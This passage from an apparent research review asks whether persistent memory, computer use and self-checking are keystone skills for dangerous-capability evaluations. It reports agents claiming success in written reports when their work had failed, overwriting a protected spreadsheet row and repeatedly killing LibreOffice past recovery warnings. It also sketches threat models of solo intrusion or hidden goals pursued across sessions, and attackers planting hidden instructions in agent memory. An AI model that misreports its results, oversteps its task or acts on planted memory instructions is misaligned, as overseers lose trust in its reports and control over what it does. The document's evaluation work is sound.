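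An evaluator of dangerous capabilities can reasonably start with a simple scaffold that has a shell and Python, but should not assume that its score is the most the model can achieve. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result when the aim is to find a model's maximum ability. The best of several noisy scores tends to be slightly too high, but overestimating a dangerous capability is safer than underestimating it. Evaluators should also report cost separately, because an attacker can repeat cheap attempts more often.

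## Persistent memory

Any agent with a shell can save notes in a file and read them later, so code execution already provides a rudimentary memory. Agents often save too little, search at the wrong moment or ignore what they find, and researchers have built many memory systems to address these problems. Whether memory is a keystone skill depends partly on which kind of memory an experiment adds.

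### Context, notes and lasting memory

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Notes kept during a task let an agent carry on after its scaffold clears or shortens the context. Memory kept between tasks lets an agent start a new run with information from earlier runs.

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers confuse context length with memory. Context length is a property of the model, while memory is a property of the whole system. An agent with a short context can finish a very long task if its scaffold summarises aggressively, and a model with a huge context window has no lasting memory if every session starts blank.

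*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, argues that longer context windows will not make external memory obsolete, because a window carries nothing into the next session. That is right about memory between tasks, but a long enough window may be a good substitute for notes kept during one task.

### How memories go wrong

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes memory as a loop. The agent picks out facts from what it has seen and writes them down. It decides whether to add, update, delete or keep entries. Later it retrieves some entries and bases its answer or next action on them.

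*Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) found that a memory system failed to record 58% of the relevant claims in the easiest material and 88% in the hardest. Meanwhile, the number of stored facts more than doubled because the system broke its knowledge into small, overlapping pieces. Its score on ordinary questions stayed near 50% throughout, so a test that scored only the answers would not have detected the decline in recording.

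*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) separates losses in writing from losses in retrieval by asking each question under three conditions. The agent first searches its memory as usual, with accuracy a(normal). It then receives the exact stored items that contain the answer, with accuracy a(stored), and finally the original event, with accuracy a(raw). The total shortfall splits into three parts:

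1 − a(normal) = [a(stored) − a(normal)] + [a(raw) − a(stored)] + [1 − a(raw)]

The total shortfall has three parts: losses in retrieval, losses in writing, and errors the model makes even when given the original material. When the agent searched a store of past records, retrieval accounted for 0.364 of a total shortfall of 0.450, or 81%. Retrieval accounted for only 6% when the agent relied on notes it had written itself. The main problem then was that the notes left things out, so better search would do little for an agent that keeps bad notes.

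An agent also has to recognise when it needs a stored memory. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026) describes an agent that posted a notice on Slack, did some other work and then had to react to the notice. Its memory system, the widely used Mem0, had stored the reference to the notice but did not recall it when needed. When Zhuang and colleagues forced extra searches at the points where a task called for personal information, Mem0's score on a benchmark of office and social media tasks rose from 29.5% to 35.3%, but the run took almost twice as long.

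An agent may retrieve the right information and still not act on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 cases in which the retrieved text included the correct, up-to-date value, and the agent acted on that value in only 30 of them.

Revision can destroy good entries or preserve bad ones. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a very small Qwen model overwrote a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while a larger model in the same family kept the fact. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in memory, which raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the planted errors were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers cited them. According to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), deleting a bad entry may not be enough, because the entry influences what the agent does and the error survives in the new entries the agent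 writes about its actions.

One remedy is to keep the original evidence beside the agent's interpretation, as Su, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*. One of their agents, playing Minecraft, had noted a sheep on a hillside. Before relying on it for food, the agent enlarged the stored picture, saw that the animal was a wolf and corrected the note.

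### Removing memory from complete agents

In October 2026, Su and colleagues published experiments on a system that stores an agent's past observations and actions in folders, along with a searchable index and the agent's own notes, plans and reusable scripts. They tested it on two long Minecraft tasks, Diamond (10 milestones, 12,000-step limit) and Dragon (24 milestones, 36,000-step limit). The table shows the average number of milestones reached over three runs for two OpenAI models.

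| | GPT-5.6 Sol, Diamond | GPT-5.6 Sol, Dragon | GPT-6 Astra, Diamond | GPT-6 Astra, Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Without stored images | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Plain log instead of an index | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| No persistent memory | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Su and colleagues also switched off consolidation, the step where the agent turns its experience into general notes and procedures. GPT-6 Astra then reached 9.0 milestones on each task. On Dragon, removing the images, the index or consolidation lowered its score by 6.3, 6.7 and 7.0 milestones respectively. These losses add up to 20, about twice the 9.7 milestones the whole memory system added, so the parts evidently depend on one another. All three reduced versions stopped between 9 and 10 milestones, perhaps because they met the same obstacle.

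The Dragon scores are good evidence that memory is a keystone skill. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with the stronger GPT-6 Astra added 0.3 milestones without persistent memory and 5.3 with it. The lack of memory therefore held back the stronger model much more than the weaker one.

The same system also raised GPT-6 Astra's average reward on circuit design in the KiCad program from 0.267 to 0.440. But most of that gain came from memory kept within each task. When Su and colleagues stopped memories from carrying over to the next task, the reward was still 0.413.

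*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) gives weaker support. In this study, one model did the task while another kept a bank of facts and past attempts. At every step, the memory model updated the bank, then either sent a short reminder or stayed silent. The researchers tested this setup on τ²-Bench, a set of 278 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In one conversation, a customer claimed Gold status, although a database lookup had shown otherwise. An agent without the memory model accepted the claim and paid compensation, while a reminder led the other agent to rely on the records.

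Success rose from 55.0% to 61.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the task and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 maintained a memory bank. In the ablation table, the complete system scored 61.2%, compared with 60.8% when Opus 4.6 had no bank but still sent reminders based on the recent conversation, a difference of about one conversation. When Sonnet 4.5 instead saw the whole bank at every step, it scored 58.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a stronger model monitoring the agent.

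The bank looks more useful if the three businesses are weighted equally. Average success is then 64.3% with the bank and 61.0% without it. But the effect varied widely between businesses, with airline success rising from 62% to 78% and telecoms success falling from 66.7% to 57.9%. Wu and colleagues also ran each conversation only once.

Ablations in *HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) show larger losses. HyMem separates a planner from the contexts in which the agent uses tools or works through hard subtasks. The planner receives only short results, and the system periodically rewrites its record into summaries of milestones, goals and useful tool experience. Removing these summaries reduced DeepSeek-V4's score from 63.0% to 54.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions over a fixed collection of documents. It reduced the score of Qwen3-32B, a much weaker model,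 from 32.0% to 13.4% on GAIA. The two tests used different models and benchmarks, so they cannot show why the second loss was about twice as large.

The 9-point loss is also larger than what memory added. A plain ReAct agent with DeepSeek-V4 scored 56.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, higher than HyMem without its summaries. HyMem discards most of the raw record and relies on the summaries instead, so removing them leaves the agent with less information than it would have had without HyMem. On GAIA, removing either the separate reasoning contexts or memory gave a score of 13.4%, close to plain ReAct's 11.8%. Qwen3-32B apparently needed both parts to get much benefit from either.

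### Swapping the notes

*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) avoids most of the usual side effects of an ablation, such as a changed prompt, by leaving the memory system in place and changing only what the agent has saved. The study gave small Qwen models a shell and a folder that lasted for one task. The tasks were online shopping, software repair, building predictive models, office work and website design. When the context was nearly full, the agent had to write a file of at most 8,192 bytes. The environment then cleared the context and told the agent where the file was, but the agent had to open it itself.

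At the first such reset, Luo and colleagues continued the same run with three copies of the agent. One kept its own notes, another received notes from a different run, and the third found its notes empty. The agent did best with its own notes, worse with the other run's notes, and worst with none. All three copies had the same model, task and history, so the difference must come from the notes. The other run's notes could not fully replace the agent's own, but they may have helped a little because they contained general advice about the environment.

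This is the clearest evidence that the content of a memory causes later success, but clearing the context left the agent dependent on its files, which guaranteed that memory would matter. The experiment therefore cannot show how much notes would help an agent that could still see its whole history. The models were also small, with 4 or 9 billion parameters, and the folder was not kept after each task.

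The study separates having a place to keep notes from knowing how to use it. Luo and colleagues trained the models with a larger Qwen model as a teacher, which scored every token (a word or piece of a word) the student wrote. The smaller student's average score rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, though its shell and folder stayed the same. The student had mainly needed to learn what to write down, because most of the gain disappeared when the researchers ignored the teacher's scores for text written into memory. When they ignored the same number of tokens at random, the average was still 63.3%.

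The trained model also saved its state more often on a separate benchmark of command-line tasks, 5.2 times per task compared with 1.7 before training. It read back 329 of its 337 notes after the next reset.

### New tasks or better scores

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) tested guidelines that models had distilled from their own earlier work. Two capable models gained 9.5 and 11.3 points, mostly on medium-difficulty tasks. Gemma-4-31B, which was too weak to apply the advice, gained nothing overall. The study concludes that memory helps a model succeed at tasks it would otherwise narrowly fail, but not at tasks it cannot do at all.

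Su and colleagues found a larger effect in an inheritance experiment. They gave new agents the memory of an earlier agent that had explored a Minecraft world, then asked them to find and mine iron, gold or diamond there. Agents with the full memory succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, compared with 1 of 12 for agents with no inherited memory. Agents whose inherited memory ended before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than those with none.

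Inherited scripts had a smaller effect on three other tasks. Every agent completed these tasks with or without the scripts, but the scripts cut the number of steps by 7% to 30%.

These findings fit together if we separate advice from facts. Advice about how to work helps an agent that can nearly do the task. An agent may finish within its budget only if it remembers a fact that would take a long search to recover, such as the location of an ore. Other tasks depend on facts that the agent cannot recover at all. In Luo and colleagues' shopping tasks, a purchase may have to match a preference that the customer revealed several purchases earlier, and an agent that has lost that preference can only guess. Memory makes such tasks possible without improving the model's reasoning.

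Persistent memory also leaves other bottlenecks in place. Zhuang and colleagues tested eight memory set-ups on tasks whose later stages depend on earlier ones. The best completed 48% of the mathematics and physics sequences but under 5% of the group travel plans.

### Better models and longer windows

*MemoryTax* (2026) compared memory systems with the simplest alternative, putting the whole record of past conversations into the context. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered 78% of questions correctly with the memory system Mem0 and 74% with the full record. The much newer GPT-6 Luna scored 80% with Mem0 and 92% with the full record. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% with both, but building the Mem0 store alone cost $25.88, while answering all the questions from the full record cost $17.84.

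This counts against elaborate memory systems but not against memory itself, because someone still has to save the old conversations and load them into the context. The approach also works only while the conversations fit in the context.

Wu and colleagues also found that the gain shrank as the model improved. Their memory agent added 6.8 points on τ²-Bench for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it added 8.3 and 2.4 points, respectively. On the Dragon task, the gain instead grew, from 4.7 milestones for GPT-5.6 Sol to 9.7 for GPT-6 Astra. Task length probably explains the difference. A customer-service conversation usually fits in the context, so memory mainly draws the model's attention to information already there, and a better model needs less of that help. Thousands of steps in Minecraft do not fit, and a better model can do more with what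 it has saved.

Memory therefore behaves like a keystone skill when a task is too long to fit in the model's context window and the environment stays much the same. For shorter tasks, it is an ordinary component that becomes less valuable as models improve.

### When stored memories do harm

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) tests for harm by running the same task with and without memory. In one case, in a game about electrical circuits, the memory contained advice to "interpret bulb behavior with caution." The agent had correctly found that something did not conduct electricity, but because of the advice it searched for faults in the circuit until time ran out. Such an entry can start as a wrong diagnosis of one failed run and then mislead the agent on tasks it would otherwise have solved.

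Accurate memories can also mislead agents. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) analysed coding tasks that agents solved without memory but failed with it. Some agents followed a memory that resembled the new task only on the surface, or applied a usually sound practice where it did not fit. Others remembered a way of checking their work, but applied it superficially and stopped with false confidence.

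Outdated records are another problem. In a pilot experiment, *When Does Memory Help?* corrupted agents' records in several ways, and only outdated records did statistically significant harm. Contradictory and distracting records had small effects. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark on which seven systems averaged 27.9%. Scores fell as later information revised the facts.

Other people can also corrupt an agent's memory on purpose. Chen and colleagues cite work in which an attacker planted hidden instructions in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation. Researchers have built a detector for such tampering, but a follow-up found that it also flagged harmless uses of memory.

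### Threats that depend on memory

Memory matters most in threat models where an agent works alone for longer than its context can hold, because its later actions depend on earlier findings that are no longer in context. Examples are a weeks-long intrusion into a computer network, an agent that has to keep itself running without its developer's help, and a long programme of automated research. An agent with a hidden goal would also need some record of its progress to pursue that goal across separate sessions.

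The experimental support for this is indirect. Luo and colleagues showed that agents need their notes after a reset, and Su and colleagues showed that knowledge of a place can pass from one agent to the next. But their agents were shopping, repairing code, designing circuits and playing Minecraft, and none worked for weeks against people trying to stop it. A real network changes more than a Minecraft world, especially once its defenders notice an intruder, so an attacker's notes would go out of date faster.

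Attackers can also make up for an agent's lack of lasting memory. A person who directs the agent every day can keep notes, and part of the record may survive in the work itself, as when the coding agents lost their context but kept their edits to the software. Lasting memory is therefore more likely to be the bottleneck for an agent acting alone than for one assisting a human attacker.

An evaluator who starts every run with an empty memory could badly underestimate what an autonomous agent can do. In the ore-finding experiment, the agents' success rate was 1 in 12 with an empty memory and 11 in 12 with an earlier explorer's notes. If a threat model allows the agent weeks of access, some of the test runs should begin with notes from earlier ones. Overseers can also read the notes, although Chen and colleagues warn that people would find it hard to audit such a memory store continuously.

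## Web navigation and computer use

Much software has no API, an interface through which other programs can control it. An agent that can read a screen and work a mouse and keyboard can use such software anyway, along with most websites. This makes computer use a plausible keystone skill. But an agent that already runs code can do many of the same jobs through a shell, so computer use may add little to what it can do.

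### How an agent operates a computer

In the most general method, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as typing text or clicking at certain coordinates. The scaffold carries out the action, takes another screenshot and repeats. Current models write the coordinates as ordinary text. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) point out in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* that only two years ago, agents relied on labels drawn over the buttons or on a separate model that located the buttons.

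An agent can also read the underlying structure of what is on the screen. A web page has a document object model, a tree of elements such as links, forms and buttons. Many desktop programs provide an accessibility tree, meant for screen readers, which lists controls with their names, values and states. The agent can then press "Save" by name without working out where the button is. It can also skip the interface and use code, for instance to edit a spreadsheet file directly.

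Each method has weaknesses. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined all three and found that they often complement each other. In one run, their agent typed a value into the image editor GIMP, but the accessibility tree did not show it. The agent took a screenshot, saw the value and went back to using the tree. In a task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 used code to edit the file behind a spreadsheet directly and overwrote a protected row.

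Computer use also depends on several separate skills. An agent first has to locate the right element on the screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill in professional software such as Photoshop, early models scored 18.9% and a later method scored 61.6% (jiayuuwang, *Why I'm Still Bullish on GUI Agents in 2026*). The scaffold can make this harder by shrinking the screenshot, because the model then has to convert every coordinate back to full size and gets no warning when it makes a mistake (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*).

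The agent also has to track state across applications, for example by remembering an amount from a receipt while filling in a claim form elsewhere. A screenshot shows only what is open now and may not show whether the agent has saved its work.

Recovering from unexpected pages is a third skill. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up keeps moving around a booking site. The agent sees the close button, but the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks. People close it easily. In another run, an agent met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly killed the office program LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings.

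### Scores since 2024

OSWorld tests agents on a real desktop with short tasks in programs such as Chrome, GIMP and LibreOffice. When it came out in 2024, the best model completed 12.2% of the tasks and people completed 72.4%. Anthropic's first computer-use model scored 14.9% later that year, and OpenAI's scored 38.1% in early 2025.

Later results come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, so the human figure is only roughly comparable. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.3% in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 at 75% in May. R&D World (2026) gives 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. In August, Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without using code or the accessibility tree, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. The agent that Yu and colleagues built at Huawei reached 93.5% in November.

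Scores on browser tasks rose in much the same way. In 2024, researchers released WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, and their own agent completed 59.1% of them. OpenAI's first computer-use agent reached 87% a year later. By June 2026, gentic.news listed H Company's Surfer 2 at 97.1%, which leaves little room for improvement. WebVoyager has no human baseline, but on WebArena, an older benchmark built on copies of ordinary websites, people completed 78% of the tasks in 2023, while the best GPT-4 agent completed 14%.

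The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. The information is often spread over several programs. When the benchmark was released in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues later reached 35.2% with Claude Opus 5. Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with credit for partly finished work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on the same kind of measure, at about 40 minutes per task.

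Among still newer models, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional jobs. Only about a third of the benchmark's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so these scores are weaker evidence of computer use ability.

As scores rose, the bottleneck seems to have moved away from clicking and typing. In the *OSWorld 2.0* runs, agents mostly did both competently, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. Not knowing which menus to use isn't the main obstacle either. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step instructions for 176 desktop tasks. The model finished a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

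### The openJiuwen ablation

Yu and colleagues built their agent on the openJiuwen framework, with Claude Opus 5 as the model. At each step, the agent chooses whether to use the graphical interface or code. Its scaffold keeps the last three screenshots and replaces older ones with a placeholder. It also sends the model "state signals", which include the number of actions left, reminders to save and warnings about repeated failures.

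The full agent scored 89.5% on 93 tasks that involve several applications. Its score fell by 6.6 percentage points when it kept only the latest screenshot and by 5.5 when it kept all of them.

Yu and colleagues give a sensible explanation for why an agent might do better with its last three screenshots than with only the latest one or all of them. An agent that copies a value from a spreadsheet into a document needs to see both windows. With only the latest screenshot, it loses sight of the spreadsheet when it switches to the document, but keeping every screenshot forces it to work out which old ones still match the screen. Three screenshots are enough to keep a recent view of each window.

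But the experiment does not establish that the number of screenshots caused the losses. Both reduced versions also had all the state signals switched off, which could account for most of the losses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not run a version with three screenshots and no signals, which would have separated the two effects.

Each configuration also ran only once. Wang and colleagues ran several versions of a different agent three times each on 361 OSWorld tasks, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 to 1.7 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. On 93 tasks, chance alone would then typically shift the difference between two single runs by about 2 to 5 points. The losses of 5.5 and 6.6 points are therefore probably real, but their size is uncertain, and the one-point gap between them could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues also chose the tasks where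 they expected the largest losses, so the loss over the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

They tested two other parts of the scaffold on different tasks, again with one run each. When they removed a preliminary pass, in which the agent checks the machine and loads advice about the software, the agent failed 3 more tasks out of 50. In two of these, it missed a convention that the advice would have supplied. In the third, it wrongly concluded that a feasible task was impossible. When they removed the checks after each action, the agent failed 2 more tasks out of 49, and neither failure came from a missing check.

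The complete openJiuwen agent scored 10 points higher than Anthropic's agent with the same model. Yu and colleagues credit the scaffold, which is broadly right, but the openJiuwen agent had a shell, while Yutori lists Anthropic's agent as having no code actions. The biggest gain, 21 points, came on operating-system tasks, where a shell is especially useful. Code execution may therefore explain some of the 10-point difference here too.

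### Keystone or substitute?

Comparing a graphical interface with a shell is difficult because the two rarely offer the same functions. Zhou and colleagues gave agents 440 desktop tasks, keeping the goals, starting files and grading the same for both interfaces. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks with the graphical interface and 24.3% with shell commands. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did far better with the graphical interface.

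The command-line agents could not write their own programs or edit files directly, and had to use a ready-made set of commands for each application. Those commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the grader's checks. When Zhou and colleagues filled the gaps in the commands, the success rate of GPT-5.5, the best command-line agent, rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The higher figure overstates what an ordinary command set would achieve, because the repairs used the grader's requirements. But the increase shows that most of the apparent advantage of using the screen came from gaps in the commands.

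Aggarwal and Welleck more closely matched the functions available through the screen and the API. They built software for four tasks, such as finding a destination in a 3D scene and marking objects in a video, and the same model could operate each program through either the screen or a text API. Its scores with the two interfaces differed by at most four points, and it scored higher with the screen on two of the four tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck note that screen-based agents used to lag far behind those with APIs, so screen use no longer seems to be the bottleneck in this kind of comparison.

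Other experiments start with an agent that can operate a computer in several ways, then add or remove one. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a model trained to use both the screen and a command line solved 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks, about 17 percentage points, when it had both than when it had only the screen. Wang and colleagues took screenshots and mouse control away from a GPT-5.4 agent but let it keep its shell and the accessibility tree. Its average score went from 65.6% to 66.1%, a difference well within the noise, but it needed 12% more steps.

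Without the screen, the agent could still press buttons and fill in fields through the accessibility tree. Removing the tree instead lowered the score by 2.8 points. Wang and colleagues did not test an agent with neither, so the experiment shows that either method can replace the other, but not how much the agent needs at least one of them.

A shell is often a good enough replacement for web navigation and computer use. On a Mac benchmark, Wang and colleagues had to select 28 tasks that needed the graphical interface, because scripts could handle many of the others. Even agents with access to the interface often avoid it. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks.

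The shell's advantage is greatest when a task involves filtering or adding up many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares phone agents on 45 tasks chosen to favour commands, and the command-line agents led by 27 to 47 points. The shell helps least with work that exists mainly on the screen. *WeaveBench* (2026) covers long tasks that need both the shell and the graphical interface, and the models that did reasonably well overall scored lowest in the two most graphical categories.

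Computer use is a keystone skill only for tasks that an agent cannot do adequately through an API, files or commands. For other tasks, giving a coding agent a browser may add little to what it can do, and removing the browser may not make it much safer.

### Where threat models need a browser

In threat models, an agent most often needs a browser to use services designed for people, for example to open an email or cloud account, buy equipment, fill in an application or contact someone through a social network. It seldom needs one to write software or analyse data. Some services offer an API to customers who already have an account, so an agent might need the browser only to sign up. A human attacker could sign up by hand, so browser skill, like lasting memory, matters most for an agent that acts alone.

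Websites use puzzles, phone verification, identity checks and payment controls to keep out automated visitors and fraudsters, and these may stop even a skilled agent. A better model may read the page more accurately, but it won't have a passport or bank card unless someone supplies one or it obtains one dishonestly.

Benchmarks usually leave out the barriers that real sites place on bots. *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own copies of 31 web services, partly to avoid these barriers. This is a sensible way to measure skill, but an agent that completes a form on a copied site might never reach the form on the real one. On live sites, evaluators can underestimate a blocked agent's skill.

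Some safety tests leave out browser skill too. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes fraud tests run by government institutes from several countries. Eighteen tasks came from a collection of harmful browser tasks, but the testers replaced the websites with simulated tools, which also kept the agents from causing real harm. A model passed a malicious task by refusing it. Such a test can show that a model is willing to attempt a fraud, but not that it could carry one out on a real website. To estimate the risk of real fraud, evaluators would need to record whether each failed attempt ended in a refusal, a mistake on the page or a block by the site.

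## Self-verification and error repair

An agent that can run programs and operate a screen can check its own work by running the code it has written, opening the file it has saved or querying the service it has set up. Many recent coding agents already check nearly everything they make, so the reminder that METR thought might be enough to bring out this skill would change little for them. They still run into trouble when a check misses an error or when they cannot fix an error they have found.

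### Starting, detecting and repairing

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured these stages separately. (This is a different team from the one that swapped agents' notes.) They use three rates:

- The start rate is the share of complete solutions that the agent goes on to check.
- The detection rate is the share of wrong solutions in which the check exposes an error.
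- The repair rate is the share of those detected errors that end in a correct final solution.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error. This division suits school mathematics problems, where a grader can point to the first wrong step, but is harder to apply to a badly configured server.

Calculating the detection rate requires knowing whether the agent's first complete solution was correct, but benchmarks grade only the last one. Luo and colleagues therefore had three language models read the record of each run and vote on which command completed the first solution. They then started a fresh copy of the environment, replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official grader. The replay gave a valid grade in 98% of cases.

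In one run, the agent had to complete a mathematical proof in Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It wrote a full proof, which the replay later showed to be wrong. The agent then compiled it, read the compiler's error message, corrected the faulty line and compiled it again successfully. Luo and colleagues count this as a check, a detection and a repair. But their definition of a first solution includes drafts that the agent itself treats as preliminary, so some of the "repair" they measure is ordinary drafting.

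### Ten agents on Terminal-Bench

Luo and colleagues ran ten models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each, with a simple scaffold that did not tell them to check their work.

| | Average | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Wrong solutions in which it detected an error | 61.4% | 48.9% | 71.5% |
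| Detected errors that it repaired | 49.4% | 23.7% | 75.7% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.7% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Solutions passing its check that were correct | 51.5% | 29.8% | 67.3% |

The start rate leaves almost no room for improvement, but it is a poor measure of quality because even listing a file to confirm that it exists counts as a check. When a check exposed an error, the error was nearly always real, but a passed check was much weaker evidence that the work was correct.

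The 51.5% figure depends on how good the first solutions were. On average, 32% of them were correct, and 90% of the correct ones passed the agent's check, as did about 39% of the wrong ones. The chance that a passing solution is correct is therefore

(0.32 × 0.90) ÷ (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.39) ≈ 52%

If the agent had been right 80% of the time at first, an answer that passed the same checks would have been correct about 90% of the time. An agent's approval of its own work is therefore least trustworthy on hard tasks, where an evaluator would most like to rely on it.

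Work after the first complete solution still raised average accuracy from 31.9% to 57.3%, a gain of 25.4 points. Multiplying each agent's rates together accounts for only about 18 or 19 of those points. Luo and colleagues count a detection only if it happens in the first round of checks, so most of the rest presumably comes from errors the agent caught later.

### Does better repair cause better results?

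Across the ten agents, repair rate and final accuracy have a correlation of 0.98, which Luo and colleagues cite as a sign of how important recovery is. Recovery may well be important, but this correlation cannot establish it. A repaired run is by definition one that ends correctly, so the repair rate is already part of final accuracy. Better models also tend to do everything better. The accuracy of the agents' first solutions, before any repair, also has a 0.98 correlation with final accuracy.

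These figures do not establish causation. The detection rate has a correlation of about −0.92 with final accuracy, but noticing errors presumably does not make an agent worse. The likelier explanation is that strong models make subtler mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models had more trouble identifying errors in answers written by more capable models. Weak models also fail on easier tasks, where a mistake often produces an obvious crash.

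The pattern fits the moving-bottleneck hypothesis, as the weaker step was repair for the small model and detection for the large one. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the ten agents, detected 70% of its wrong solutions but repaired only 24% of the errors it detected. GPT-5.5 detected 50% and repaired 75% of those.

Training gives better evidence about cause because it deliberately changes the agent. Luo and colleagues let a small Qwen model work until it had a complete solution, then handed the same session to a stronger teacher model, GLM-5.2, with instructions to check the solution, fix any defect and check again. They kept the successful runs and trained the small model to imitate only the teacher's part. For comparison, they trained other copies on runs of the same tasks that the teacher had done from the start. The table gives the success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

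| Student | Before training | Trained on the teacher's whole runs | Trained on the teacher's checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Training on checks and repairs added 12.7 points on average. Of these, 7.2 came from what the student did after its first solution and 5.5 from better first solutions, before any checking, so the training evidently taught some general problem-solving as well. The trained students also wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text per solved task, but length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the students trained on whole runs wrote nearly as much and improved less.

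### What repair is worth on a long task

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. Without repair, it succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time. Now let the agent catch a share d of its errors and repair a share r of those it catches. If e is the error rate per step and n the number of steps, its chance of success is

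[1 − e × (1 − d × r)]ⁿ

| Errors caught | Caught errors repaired | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% |
| 61% | 49% | about 50% |
| 90% | 49% | 57% |
| 61% | 90% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% |

The second row uses the averages from Luo and colleagues. With those averages, better detection alone would add 7 points and better repair alone would add 14, but both together would add 33, so the interaction effect is about 12 points.

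Applying these averages to single steps is only an illustration, because Luo and colleagues measured them on whole solutions. A mistake in one step may be easier to catch if a tool reports an error immediately, or harder if the mistake causes no problems until much later. The formula also assumes independent errors and leaves out false alarms, which can lead an agent to spoil correct work.

In *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), agents recovered without help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in OSWorld's desktop tasks and from 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. Those rates would give success rates of 64% and 51% in the 100-step example. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from only 18.7% of its faulty steps, which would give a success rate of 44%.

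Duan and colleagues also found that partial repair helped very little. Agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60% of their tasks. Those that recovered from only some completed 18%, slightly fewer than the 21% for agents that recovered from none. Easier tasks probably have both more recoveries and more successes, so the 60% overstates the benefit of repair. Still, we would expect this pattern if any one remaining error can make the task fail.

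Error control can work over very long tasks when each step is small and has a definite answer. The 2025 paper *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a system that completed the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. A system that got each move right 99% of the time would almost certainly fail. This one sampled several answers for every move and chose between them by vote. The method worked because the samples seldom made the same mistake and because the puzzle, unlike most tasks in dangerous capability evaluations, divides neatly into moves.

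### Checking the wrong thing

An agent can check its work carefully and still learn nothing useful if the check tests something other than what the task requires. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and a blank virtual machine, and asked them to get the software running. A hidden grader then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper. The best of five models succeeded on 51% of the 51 tasks and the worst on 8%.

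The agents failed 181 runs, and in 102 of those the agent stopped on its own before reaching a time or step limit. In 60 of the 102, the agent claimed success in its written report. In another 32, it claimed only partial success, so it had detected that something was missing but gave up. Those 32 runs show a failure of repair or persistence more than detection.

The two weakest models account for 70 of the 102 early stops. The other 32 came from the three stronger models, and in every one the agent had run a substantial check and reported success. One of these agents had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. It tested the method on a toy model and the test passed, but the paper's experiment needed another software library, which the agent had never installed.

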